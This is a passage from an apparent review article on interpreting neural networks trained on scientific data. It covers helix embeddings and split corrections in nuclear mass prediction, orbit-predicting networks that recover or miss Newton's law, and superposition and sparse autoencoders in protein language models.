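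They argue that the helix is the most efficient solution, and support this with a simulation rather than a proof. They generated artificial nuclei whose binding energy contained only the volume and asymmetry terms, and matched every nucleus (Z, N) with its mirror image (N, Z). A network trained on these data formed an almost symmetrical double helix, so a helix doesn't require shells, pairing or electric repulsion. In the artificial data the most stable nuclei have Z = N, so the links between the two helices are parallel. The links tilt in the network trained on real data because protons repel each other, so large stable nuclei need extra neutrons. Shell effects tilt them further near the magic numbers.

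The account also predicts the length of a turn. If the data contain n isotopes of an element (nuclei with the same Z and different N), each step along the helix should turn it by about 360°/n. The differences N − Z then spread over one full circle, and no two share a position. This prediction helps distinguish the helix from waves that PCA creates by itself. In a random walk, the length of the whole sequence sets the length of the waves, whereas here the number of isotopes should set it. One could test this by changing the number of isotopes in the artificial data and measuring the turns.

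### Recovering Z − N from the two circles

To compute the asymmetry term, the network has to combine a position on the proton circle with a position on the neutron circle. Call the coordinates on the second and third components Z₂ and Z₃ for protons, and N₂ and N₃ for neutrons. Richardson and colleagues use this pair of combinations:

(Z₂N₂ − Z₃N₃, Z₂N₃ + Z₃N₂).

These are the Clock's identities for adding two angles. If the angle for protons is ωZ, the pair gives Z − N only if the angle for neutrons is −ωN, which means that the two helices wind in opposite directions. With ω = 12°, the calculation for 20 protons and 25 neutrons runs as follows:

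1. The proton angle is 12° × 20 = 240°, so the coordinates are (−0.5, −0.87).
2. The neutron angle is −12° × 25 = −300°, which is the same as 60°, so the coordinates are (0.5, 0.87).
3. The pair comes to (0.5, −0.87), which is the point at −60°, or 12° × (20 − 25).

For 30 protons and 35 neutrons, the angles are 0° and −60°, and the pair is again (0.5, −0.87). If both helices wound the same way, these combinations would give Z + N instead, and the network would need Z₂N₂ + Z₃N₃ and Z₃N₂ − Z₂N₃, which subtract the angles. It could learn either arrangement equally well because it has separate weights for the proton and neutron coordinates. The strands of real DNA wind the same way, so the title's comparison is loose in this respect.

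Since the network has no attention, it has to approximate the products with sums and clipping, as the Pizza does. The result still isn't the asymmetry term. The first coordinate, cos(ω(Z − N)), is highest when Z = N and follows a parabola close to that peak, but half a turn away it has fallen by 2, while the matching parabola has fallen by 4.9. Later layers have to correct the shape and also divide by A. The derivation explains how the difference between Z and N becomes available to those layers, but not how they carry out these steps.

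### Stretching the frozen network

Richardson and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation by freezing the later layers and changing the embeddings. When they multiplied the positions along the axis by a factor, the volume term in the network's output changed by the same factor. When they scaled the helices' radius, the asymmetry term changed in proportion. If the network multiplied coordinates directly, as attention can, the asymmetry term would have grown with the square of the radius.

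The result for the radius confirms Kitouni and colleagues' hypothesis that the radius sets the strength of the asymmetry term. However, the researchers state both results for simplified formulas, and the formula for the radius has only the two terms in the artificial data. The tests show what each part of the helix does, but not how closely a network trained on real nuclei follows the scheme.

This account fits the earlier finding that the helix disappears without weight decay. Because two terms of a formula from 1935 and a penalty on large weights are enough to produce the helix, a physicist who studied it would at best recover those two terms.

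The magic numbers do not stand out in the new embeddings, although Kitouni and colleagues had reported a "prominent emergence" of shell structure in NuCLR. Richardson's team attribute the difference to the training data, because NuCLR also learned separation energies, which depend more on shells.

### From components to a split formula

Shell effects do appear in the last layer before the output. As in the 2024 study, each principal component of this layer adds its own part to the predicted energy. Richardson and colleagues describe the components as follows:

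| Component | What it resembles |
|---|---|
| First | Mainly the volume term |
| First and second added together | The mass formula, apart from shell effects |
| Third | Roughly a straight line in Z − N |
| Fifth | Overlaps strongly with the pairing term |
| All after the third, added together | A function of Z plus a function of N, to within about 0.1 MeV |

Adding the first two components before comparing them with the mass formula improves on the 2024 method, because PCA then doesn't have to separate the volume and surface terms. Fitting the third component required a Wigner term, proportional to |Z − N|/A, which accounts for a kink in the binding energies where Z = N.

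The last row of the table is the main finding about the network's accuracy. The fine corrections approximately split:

correction(Z, N) ≈ F_Z(Z) + F_N(N).

Richardson's team call this Jaffe factorisation, after Bob Jaffe, who was an undergraduate when he described it in a 1969 paper with Garvey, Kelson and two others. The name is slightly misleading, because the parts are added rather than multiplied. The rule uses 249 constants, one for each proton number and one for each neutron number, and none for individual nuclei.

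The physical reason is that protons and neutrons fill separate sets of energy levels. If the levels barely change between neighbouring nuclei, the binding energy is a sum over the filled proton levels plus a sum over the filled neutron levels. The levels change more across larger parts of the nuclear chart, the grid of nuclei arranged by Z and N, so the binding energy separates this way only within a small region.

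### The Garvey-Kelson relations

Garvey and Kelson had already published a related rule in 1966. Their relations combine the masses or binding energies of six neighbouring nuclei so that the total is close to zero. For nuclei with more neutrons than protons, the signs are:

| | N | N + 1 | N + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Z** | − | + | |
| **Z − 1** | + | | − |
| **Z − 2** | | − | + |

Every row and column contains one plus and one minus, so any function of Z alone or N alone cancels. If you know five of the energies, you can estimate the sixth.

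The relation does not quite imply the split, because nuclei with the same mass number A also pair up with opposite signs, so any function of A cancels too. Another relation, with the six nuclei arranged differently, cancels any function of N − Z instead. If both relations held exactly, the energies would be a function of Z plus a function of N, possibly plus a constant times ZN and a term that depends on whether A is odd or even. The 1969 paper also has two terms that do not split, which Richardson and colleagues absorb, one into the asymmetry term and the other into the pairing term.

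### Which neighbours are worth using

We can test the split without a network by taking a good physics model, calculating its errors for the measured neighbours of a nucleus, and using their average to correct the prediction for that nucleus. If the errors split into a part for Z and a part for N, the best neighbours to use are those with the same Z or the same N as the nucleus.

For example, suppose the error is Z² + N². For Z = 5 and N = 7, it is 25 + 49 = 74.

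- The four neighbours in the same row or column have errors of 61, 89, 65 and 85, which average 75.
- The four diagonal neighbours have errors of 52, 80, 72 and 100, which average 76.

The first estimate is off by 1 and the second by 2. A neighbour with the same Z has the right value of F_Z, so only its F_N is wrong, whereas both are wrong for a diagonal neighbour. The ratio of 2 holds for any functions F_Z and F_N, unless the estimate is already exact.

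Richardson and colleagues applied this to WS4, the fourth Weizsäcker-Skyrme model and the most precise non-AI model they know of. It combines a refined liquid drop formula, which has nine fitted parameters, with shell corrections from a simplified quantum calculation, which has ten. According to *Interpretable hybrid nuclear mass prediction based on term-by-term model discrepancies* (2026), researchers have used WS4 widely in astrophysical simulations and in the search for long-lived superheavy nuclei.

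These are the root-mean-square errors after each correction, with closer neighbours counting for more:

| Neighbours used to correct WS4 | Error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| All eight nearest | 207 |
| Same row or column, one step away | 175 |
| Diagonal, one step each way | 277 |
| Same row or column, two steps away | 186 |
| Same row or column, one or two steps away | 160 |
| The other 16 nuclei within two steps | 242 |

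Distance, rather than the split, could explain part of the difference between 175 and 277 keV. Diagonal neighbours are 1.4 steps away, so for any smoothly varying error they would give about twice the mistake of neighbours one step away, whether or not the error splits. The neighbours two steps away provide a better test. If the errors were merely smooth, these would do worse than the diagonal ones because they are farther away, yet they reduce the error to 186 keV while the diagonal ones leave it almost unchanged.

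The simple average is still flawed because a neighbour with the same Z also brings in WS4's error for a different N. Richardson's team therefore estimated the two parts together by fitting a correction for each row and each column to as many as 24 neighbours in a five-by-five grid. Where a nucleus had too few measured neighbours, they used the simple average. This method reduced WS4's error to 115 keV.

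### How accurate each model is

The researchers compared the models on 2,325 nuclei with at least 12 protons and 12 neutrons, leaving out those whose measured binding energy is uncertain by more than 100 keV. They predicted each nucleus with a model fitted without it, except for models with few parameters, such as the mass formula and WS4. This precaution is important for networks because one with enough weights can fit its training data closely without predicting other nuclei well. The new network reproduces its own training data to within 10 keV.

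| Model | Error (MeV) |
|---|---|
| Liquid drop (the 1935 mass formula) | 3.0 |
| Symbolic model with one constant for each Z and N | 0.37 |
| WS4 | 0.28 |
| Symbolic model with local corrections | 0.18 |
| Earlier multi-task network | 0.13 |
| WS4 with fitted local corrections | 0.115 |

The symbolic model is a formula that Richardson and colleagues built after studying the components. With all its constants, it is less accurate than WS4, which has 19 parameters. It becomes more accurate than WS4 only when it is corrected using neighbouring measurements.

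According to the supplement to the paper by Richardson and colleagues, the 0.13 MeV figure comes from the multi-task network in the 2023 and 2024 studies, which also learned other quantities. The analysis of the components therefore concerns a simplified version of the network that set the record. A summary on the website of the institute that funded the work instead attributes the figure to the new network.

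The mass formula has an error of 3.0 MeV, compared with 4.6 MeV for the symbolic regression formula from 2024. This adds to the doubt about the 2024 formula, although the 2024 data included more nuclei, some with estimated values.

### Whether the network discovered anything

Richardson and colleagues describe their model as "based on physics deduced by AI". They also attribute almost all of its improvement over symbolic models to Jaffe's observation, and they thank Jaffe for telling them about his undergraduate work and pointing them to the rule. So someone who already knew the rule helped them identify it, much as Kitouni and colleagues could identify their staircase because shell theory existed.

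Physicists were using the rule to make detailed mass tables half a century ago, although the institute's summary of the work of Richardson and colleagues describes Jaffe's observation as "noted but never fully exploited in mass formulas". Jänecke's *Updated mass predictions from the Garvey–Kelson mass relations* (1976) took the most general solution of one relation, fitted about 500 parameters, and calculated some 5,000 masses. Another table in the same journal volume, *Ensemble averaging of mass values*, has an average deviation of 102 keV from the known masses. That figure isn't comparable with the 115 keV above, because it is a mean absolute deviation and covers a different set of nuclei.

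People also supplied much of the symbolic model. Its electric, asymmetry and pairing terms come from WS4. The researchers drew on shell theory to add corrections around nickel-56, nickel-78, tin-100 and lead-208, which are doubly magic, meaning that both Z and N are magic numbers. Each correction shrinks as Z and N move away from the values for that nucleus.

Even the volume term stays in the formula only because the researchers constrained the fit. Since a_V A = a_V Z + a_V N, the 249 constants can absorb the term completely. For iron-56, 884.8 MeV of volume energy can be moved into the constants, with 410.8 MeV added to the one for 26 protons and 474.0 MeV to the one for 30 neutrons. The prediction stays the same, so accuracy alone does not single out the version with a volume term. To keep the constants from absorbing the term, the researchers penalised large constants and any departure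 of the physical terms from their earlier values. They are open about this and give a good reason, that the formula would otherwise lose its physical meaning.

The network's design could also explain why its components split into a term for Z plus a term for N. The network receives separate embeddings for Z and N and carries its inputs forward past the clipping steps, so it can easily read one number from each embedding and add them. Weight decay favours such simple solutions. A split formula is also quite flexible, with only about nine nuclei per constant. The paper's comparison with WS4 avoids both problems because it involves no network and no table of 249 constants. WS4's errors behave as the rule predicts, which is good evidence that the split is a fact about nuclei.

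That test also produced the most useful result in the paper. Anyone with WS4 and a table of measured masses can apply the local correction, so unlike the helix, it is useful beyond prediction. The general idea is older. *Combined Garvey Kelson Relations for Mass Determinations and Machine Learning* (Bentley, Fiorito and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 proposal to improve mass models with the Garvey-Kelson relations. Richardson's version has a clear advantage over the relations where few neighbours are known. Here, studying a network led to a better use of a known rule, with help from one of the people who had found it.

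The work has had little outside scrutiny. When Richardson presented it at an American Physical Society meeting in April 2026, the abstract listed only the preprint as its publication. No other team seems to have published an attempt to retrain the network and repeat the analysis.

### How far the predictions reach

Hiding one nucleus at a time leaves its neighbours in place, so most of the 2,325 tests measure interpolation. Richardson and colleagues partly address this by sorting the nuclei according to how many of their 24 neighbours appear in the data. The table gives the errors in keV:

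| Neighbours in the data | WS4 | WS4 with Garvey-Kelson correction | WS4 with local split correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 268 | 93 | 94 |
| 11–19 | 300 | 161 | 160 |
| 1–10 | 391 | 293 | 207 |

The two corrections are equally good in the middle of the chart. At the edges, where physicists most need help, the split correction almost halves WS4's error, while the Garvey-Kelson correction removes only a quarter of it. Even the nuclei tested there have at least one measured neighbour. More than two steps from the nearest measurement, there is nothing to average, so going further requires treating predictions as data.

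Bentley and colleagues tried this with the Garvey-Kelson relations. They first show that the relations, which many machine-learning studies use to check or train their models, do not sum to zero as reliably as those studies assume. The deviations are largest near N = Z, where the binding energies have a kink. They then searched through combinations of the relations and found one that predicts the middle nucleus of a five-by-five grid with a standard deviation of 129 keV. The best combination for the corners, which extends the chart outwards, has a standard deviation of 472 keV.

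They then applied the corner relation repeatedly to nuclei with more and more neutrons. The results generally agreed with other mass models for about the first ten neutrons beyond the last measured nucleus, then drifted away from them. For hafnium, 35 neutrons out, the predicted binding energy was about 10 MeV below the lowest prediction from the five models they compared. Nobody has measured these nuclei, so we can't tell from the comparison which prediction is right. The comparison also tests the Garvey-Kelson relations rather than the split correction, which might drift more slowly or more quickly.

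The local correction also retains WS4's errors for nuclei far from the data. *Further exploration of the machine-learning-based nuclear mass table* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models on 23 nuclei with new measurements since 2022. WS4's error was 1.058 MeV, nearly four times its error on the 2,325 nuclei. Models refined with machine learning had errors between 0.51 and 0.58 MeV. With so few nuclei, the results depend heavily on which ones are included. On another 13 new measurements, which Bentley and colleagues chose because all the surrounding masses were known, WS4 was off by only 0.345 MeV on average.

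Other work from 2026 also tries to make mass predictions readable. *Bridging Theory and Data* (2026) uses interpretable machine learning to correct existing mass models. *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* tests more thoroughly what a readable design gains. Its networks learn the part of the binding energy that the mass formula misses, using nuclei measured by 2016, and then predict it for 71 nuclei that first appeared in the 2020 data. The network that must produce a weighted sum of symmetry quantities had an error of 0.412 MeV, compared with 0.856 and 0.831 MeV for two ordinary networks given the same quantities as inputs. When trained on only a fifth of the older data, the constrained network had an error of 0.774 MeV, which is still lower than both.

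Those 71 nuclei lie only one or two neutrons beyond the training data. To keep the networks from drifting when predicting up to 40 neutrons further out, the researchers added 50 predictions from WS3, the predecessor of WS4. The results then stayed within about 5 MeV of an independent model on average, but the researchers acknowledge that this largely reflects the WS3 values. They also simulated how merging neutron stars produce heavy elements. All their networks gave nearly the same abundances, so the simulation cannot be used to distinguish a good mass model from a slightly worse one.

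Their study also addresses the sceptic's concern about seeds. They trained the constrained network 30 times, using ten seeds and three kinds of clipping function. The same two symmetry quantities contributed most in every run, and the full ranking was identical in 27 of them. The quantity that contributed most contains a term in |N − Z|, the same kink that Richardson's team needed for their third component. This agreement is encouraging, although people chose the term in both cases.

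Liu, Manzhos and Wu (2025), in *Nuclear Mass Predictions Using a Neural Network with Additive Gaussian Process Regression-Optimized Activation Functions*, found that the best hyperparameters for interpolating between known nuclei differ from the best ones for extrapolating beyond them. Their method differs from Richardson's, but if the same holds for networks like hers, the version that best predicts hidden nuclei in the middle of the chart may be the wrong one to interpret to learn about the edges.

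## Planetary orbits: a law recovered and a law missed

Nobody has a complete formula for nuclear masses to compare a network with. For planetary orbits, physicists have had one for more than three centuries. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force between every pair of bodies,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

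where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict a planet's position almost as well as Newton's law does, but the law also covers tides, falling objects and the pull of one planet on another. Two research groups trained networks on orbits and searched for this law in what the networks had learned. One group found it, and the other got formulas that make no physical sense.

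### A network with a place for the force

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals. They trained on 30 years of data and kept the next three for validation. Their network is a graph network, which treats the solar system as a set of points with a line between each of the 465 pairs. It calculates accelerations as follows:

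1. For each pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the two bodies and one adjustable number per body. It outputs a vector, which has a size and a direction.
2. One body in the pair receives this vector, and the other receives its exact opposite.
3. The graph network adds up all the vectors that a body receives.
4. It divides the total by the body's adjustable number, which gives the predicted acceleration.

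Training adjusted the small network and the number assigned to each body together until the predicted accelerations matched the data. The researchers fixed the Sun's number at 1, because doubling every mass and every force would leave the accelerations unchanged. On the validation years, the mean squared relative error was about 0.2%.

They then applied symbolic regression, the kind of formula search that Kitouni and colleagues used on nuclear components, to the small network from step 1. The search could add, subtract, multiply and divide. It scored each formula by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. Out of more than 100 million candidates, the highest score went to

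**F** = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement vector. This is Newton's law with the direction included. (The extra r in the denominator cancels the length of **r**.)

The adjustable numbers turned out to be relative masses, with a mean error of 9.1% across bodies and seeds. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted from the true positions after several months.

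The remaining errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so you can only measure that mass from the motion of its neighbours.

### What the design supplied and what the data supplied

Step 2 is Newton's third law of motion, and step 4 is his second. Steps 1 and 3 assume that forces act between pairs of bodies and add up. The network receives only relative positions, so it treats every place alike. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the data at random during training to help it learn to treat every direction alike, and they gave it the logarithm of each distance, which turns an inverse-square law into a straight line. They acknowledge that the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions.

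The network's design did not determine how the force depends on distance and mass. The same network could have represented springs, whose pull grows with distance. The inverse-square law and the relative masses therefore came from the data, while people supplied the idea that there was a force. The data were also unusually helpful, because NASA's scientists calculate the orbits in its database by taking equations of motion that already include gravity and fitting them to observations.

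This network, like the nuclear models with readable structure built in, provides little evidence about whether ordinary networks arrange knowledge readably by themselves. The researchers designed one part of it to represent the force, then fitted a formula to that part's inputs and outputs without examining any neurons or principal components inside it.

### A transformer that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) built no physics into their network. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, covering 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun) on either side of the star. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position, as a language model predicts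 the next word.

On solar systems outside the training data, the model's predictions had an R² (the share of the variance they explain) above 0.9999. Their mean squared error was about 6,100 times lower than that of repeating the planet's last known position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,100 times lower when predicting 100 steps ahead.

### The inductive bias probe

The researchers wanted to know whether the transformer would also handle new tasks as a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would. A few examples never determine a single answer for every other case, so any learner has to favour some ways of extending them over others. This tendency is its inductive bias. The inductive bias probe measures it from behaviour, without looking inside the network:

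1. Choose a world model, which specifies the state of each situation. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. Vafa and colleagues made 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and every answer was a weighted sum of the state's six numbers.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each task, which means training it a little further.
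4. Use all the copies to predict answers for the same new inputs.
5. For each pair of inputs, compare the predictions across tasks. In the version for orbits, the measure is

   I(x, x′) = −average over tasks of (prediction for x − prediction for x′)².

The general definition also allows other measures of error, and a function that converts one prediction into the other before comparing them.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state as its input. Group the pairs of inputs by their oracle score and average the network's score in each group. If the network extends the examples as the oracle does, each group's average matches its oracle score.

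An invented example with three tasks and three inputs illustrates step 5:

| Input | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 2.1 | 4.8 | −1.0 |
| C | −3.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

A and B score −(0.01 + 0.04 + 0)/3 ≈ −0.02, and A and C score −(25 + 16 + 25)/3 = −22. This is the right pattern if moments A and B have almost the same state and moment C has a very different one. But the transformer trained on orbits often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

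Part of this failure may be unavoidable. The simulated planets did not pull on one another and barely moved their stars, so a planet's mass had almost no effect on the positions, as with Mercury in the work of Lemos and colleagues. Even a perfect application of Newton's laws could not have recovered the planets' masses, which were part of the state. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably, and gave it two answers from each orbit before asking for the rest. It still did poorly, so the missing masses cannot fully explain the failure.

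### Five formulas for one force

The researchers also tested the force directly by fine-tuning the transformer on 1% of the true force vectors for the planets of our solar system. They scaled the forces within each orbit so that the largest was 1, so the planet's mass didn't matter. The transformer predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. They did this for five random samples, which they call galaxies:

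| Sample | Formula returned (F is proportional to) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^(m₂))) |

For comparison, they predicted the force at each point from the two points with the most similar true states. The formula search recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a model that had the state.

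Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the formulas are weak evidence for this. All five samples came from the same test set and the same fine-tuned network, so the differences between the formulas could come from the search. Three of the formulas do not contain the distance. They vary by less than a factor of two, because the cosine of a sine or cosine always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas Newton's force changes by a factor of almost 20,000 between 0.3 and 42 AU, the range of orbit sizes in the simulation. A formula search returns a formula even when the predictions follow no simple rule. The table shows that the transformer's force predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not what they follow instead.

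### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues investigated why the transformer failed and how to fix it. Liu had led the 2022 study that found the circle in modular addition. They began with the embeddings of the 7,000 bins in the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. As with the integers in modular addition, the network has to learn which bins are neighbours. The researchers tried to recover the coordinates with a linear probe, a weighted sum of internal numbers fitted to a known quantity. The probe reached an R² of only about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without a good map cannot calculate distances, and so cannot calculate gravity.

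In small experiments with sine waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training positions D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

Using continuous coordinates instead of bins avoids the problem because neighbouring positions are then close together from the start, a property called spatial smoothness. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. These errors often sent the planet into the Sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust to them. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better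 predictions than bins for every amount of data Liu and colleagues tried.

The networks now predicted orbits well but still represented the force only roughly. Liu and colleagues suspected that this depended on the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. There are at least two ways to predict the next position:

- **Newton-like:** Calculate the acceleration from the current position, then use next ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration. This needs only two positions.
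- **Kepler-like:** Fit an ellipse to all the past positions and continue along it.

For a planet on a circle of radius 1, in units where GM = 1 (M is the star's mass), the acceleration also has size 1. Suppose the time step is 0.2, the current position is (1, 0) and the previous one was (0.9801, −0.1987). Continuing in a straight line would put the planet at (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity adds 0.04 × (−1, 0), which gives (0.9799, 0.1987). The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

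Liu and colleagues trained networks with different context lengths on simulated ellipses and used linear probes to look for the force and for the parameters of the ellipse, such as the lengths of its axes. These are the approximate R² values:

| Context length | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Between these two lengths, the ellipse scores rose and the force scores fell as the context grew. The networks with longer contexts also predicted orbits more accurately because, according to Liu and colleagues, a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. If you chose a network by its predictions alone, you would pick one with a poorer representation of the force.

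This looks like a physical counterpart of the Clock and the Pizza, with context length in place of the attention rate, but the evidence for two algorithms is weaker. Rearranging the Newton-like formula shows that the acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of the previous, current and next positions. A linear probe can therefore read the components of the force from a network that keeps the first two positions and accurately predicts the third, even if the network never calculates a force as a separate step. This cannot explain the high score for the force's strength, which is not a weighted sum of positions, or the lower score with a long context. However, Liu and colleagues do not report changing the force or the ellipse inside a network to see whether its predictions change to match.

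In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu replies to Vafa and colleagues that their transformer learned Kepler's laws. His experiments support this for the networks with continuous coordinates, but they don't establish it for the original transformer, whose map of space he considers too poor for the purpose. He also argues more generally that several world models can perform equally well when a network has only one task.

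Vafa and colleagues simulated planets that did not pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and they generated the positions by solving Kepler's equation. A network that fitted ellipses would have learned something true about every orbit, and the training task did not reward it for learning more. In the data Lemos and colleagues used, the planets and moons do disturb one another. Liu suggests training on more varied tasks, including chaotic motion, which ellipses do not describe.

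### Absent or only unused

Neither a failed transfer nor the poor map in the embeddings proves that the network lacks the relevant information. Every bin still has its own embedding, so later layers could use the exact position in some form that a linear probe misses. Liu and colleagues concede that the map might be stored nonlinearly.

Two other experiments by Vafa and colleagues show that there can be a large gap between having information and using it. They gave three leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the other moments were poor. All three had trained on large amounts of text about physics and could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did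 not apply it.

The other experiment used Othello, a board game in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. A transformer trained to predict moves did no better on the inductive bias probe than an untrained one. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more tiles, the network already trained on moves was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. The network trained on moves evidently contained useful information about the board that the probe had not detected. It also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves, which suggests that it kept mainly the information it needed to predict moves.

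Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, tested whether networks use the information they encode. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, including a planet under an inverse-square force. They then found the direction in the activations that best encoded the system's energy and replaced the value along it with one from another state. They measured how closely the output followed the new energy as a correlation, which is near 1 if the output changes to match and near 0 if the replacement has no effect.

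| System | R² for reading out the energy | Correlation, next state | Correlation, energy-related output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Planet | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |

For the last column, they kept the network's features fixed and trained a new output that depends on the energy. The new output could use the energy information, but the network had not been using it to predict motion. They caution that a network may store the energy in several places, so changing only one could understate how much the network uses it. Energy is not force, so this does not settle what happened in Vafa's transformer. But it shows that a linear probe can find a physical quantity that plays no part in the predictions, which is also a reason for caution about the Newton-like and Kepler-like networks.

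Another option is to add physics to the training. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers on binned orbits and also required them to report each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. This improved the networks' forecasts, although they did not use the reported value when forecasting. The researchers caution that a better estimate of a physical quantity does not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

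Vafa's result is best read as showing that the law was not available in a form that a few examples could bring out. For someone hoping to learn physics from the network, this is almost as bad as the law being absent. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites the result to support a broader objection, that interpretability "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". The work of Lemos and colleagues partly answers this objection. They did obtain a law of nature from a network, but they had constrained the training so that one part of the model would correspond to something in the world.

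Either network could mislead a researcher who does not already know the law, but the mistake would be easier to discover with Vafa's transformer. Its formulas disagree from sample to sample, so repeating the search would show that they are unreliable. A Kepler-like network's ellipses would be consistent and would accurately describe every orbit in the data, so the researcher would have no sign that they fail once the planets pull on one another.

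## Proteins: single neurons compared with combinations of neurons

Physicists could compare the formulas from the orbit networks with a known law. Biologists have no such law for proteins, but they have large databases of known protein parts, so researchers can check thousands of pieces of a network against established biology. This makes protein networks useful for studying which pieces to examine. In modular addition, single neurons followed single waves, while the nuclear studies used principal components. In protein networks, researchers have compared single neurons with directions, which are combinations of neurons, found by a sparse autoencoder.

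### Protein language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein language model is a transformer trained to fill in hidden letters in these strings. Its training data don't include the proteins' shapes or functions.

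Even so, some of what the model learns corresponds to the protein's shape. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that up to 63% of the strongest attention weights in such models link amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. It warns that this correlation does not prove that the models use structure to make their predictions. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, cite evidence that the models mainly store patterns of coevolution (positions that tend to change together as proteins evolve) and have not learned the physics of folding.

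### Superposition

A layer with a few hundred neurons cannot give each of several thousand concepts its own neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept is represented by a direction that combines several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several concepts. This arrangement, called superposition, is one explanation for polysemantic neurons.

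In an invented example with two neurons, concept A has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and concept B has (0.8, −0.6). A at strength 5 gives the activations (3, 4), and B at strength 5 gives (4, −3). Neuron 1 is active for both, so you can't identify the concept from its value alone. But you can recover the strength of A as 0.6 × neuron 1 + 0.8 × neuron 2, and the strength of B as 0.8 × neuron 1 − 0.6 × neuron 2.

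Two neurons can also hold a third concept, C, with the direction (−1, 0). The last three columns give the recovered strengths, with negative values set to zero:

| Concepts present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| A and B | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| A and C | −2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The scheme works for each concept alone, but A and C partly cancel when they occur together. Superposition therefore causes little interference when concepts rarely coincide. The amount of superposition in a network also depends on training. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that changing the weight decay changes the degree of superposition in small models, and that these models represent frequent concepts better than rare ones.

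### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to find the concepts' directions when nobody knows them. Researchers train it on the activations of the network they want to study. For a list of activations **x**, it does the following:

1. The encoder calculates an activation fᵢ for each of a large number of features. It takes a weighted sum of the entries of **x** for each feature and sets negative results to zero.
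2. The decoder rebuilds the original list as **x̂** = **b** + f₁**d**₁ + f₂**d**₂ + …, where **dᵢ** is the direction of feature i and **b** is a constant.

Training minimises the loss

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt list. The second part penalises active features, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each **dᵢ**, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the second penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

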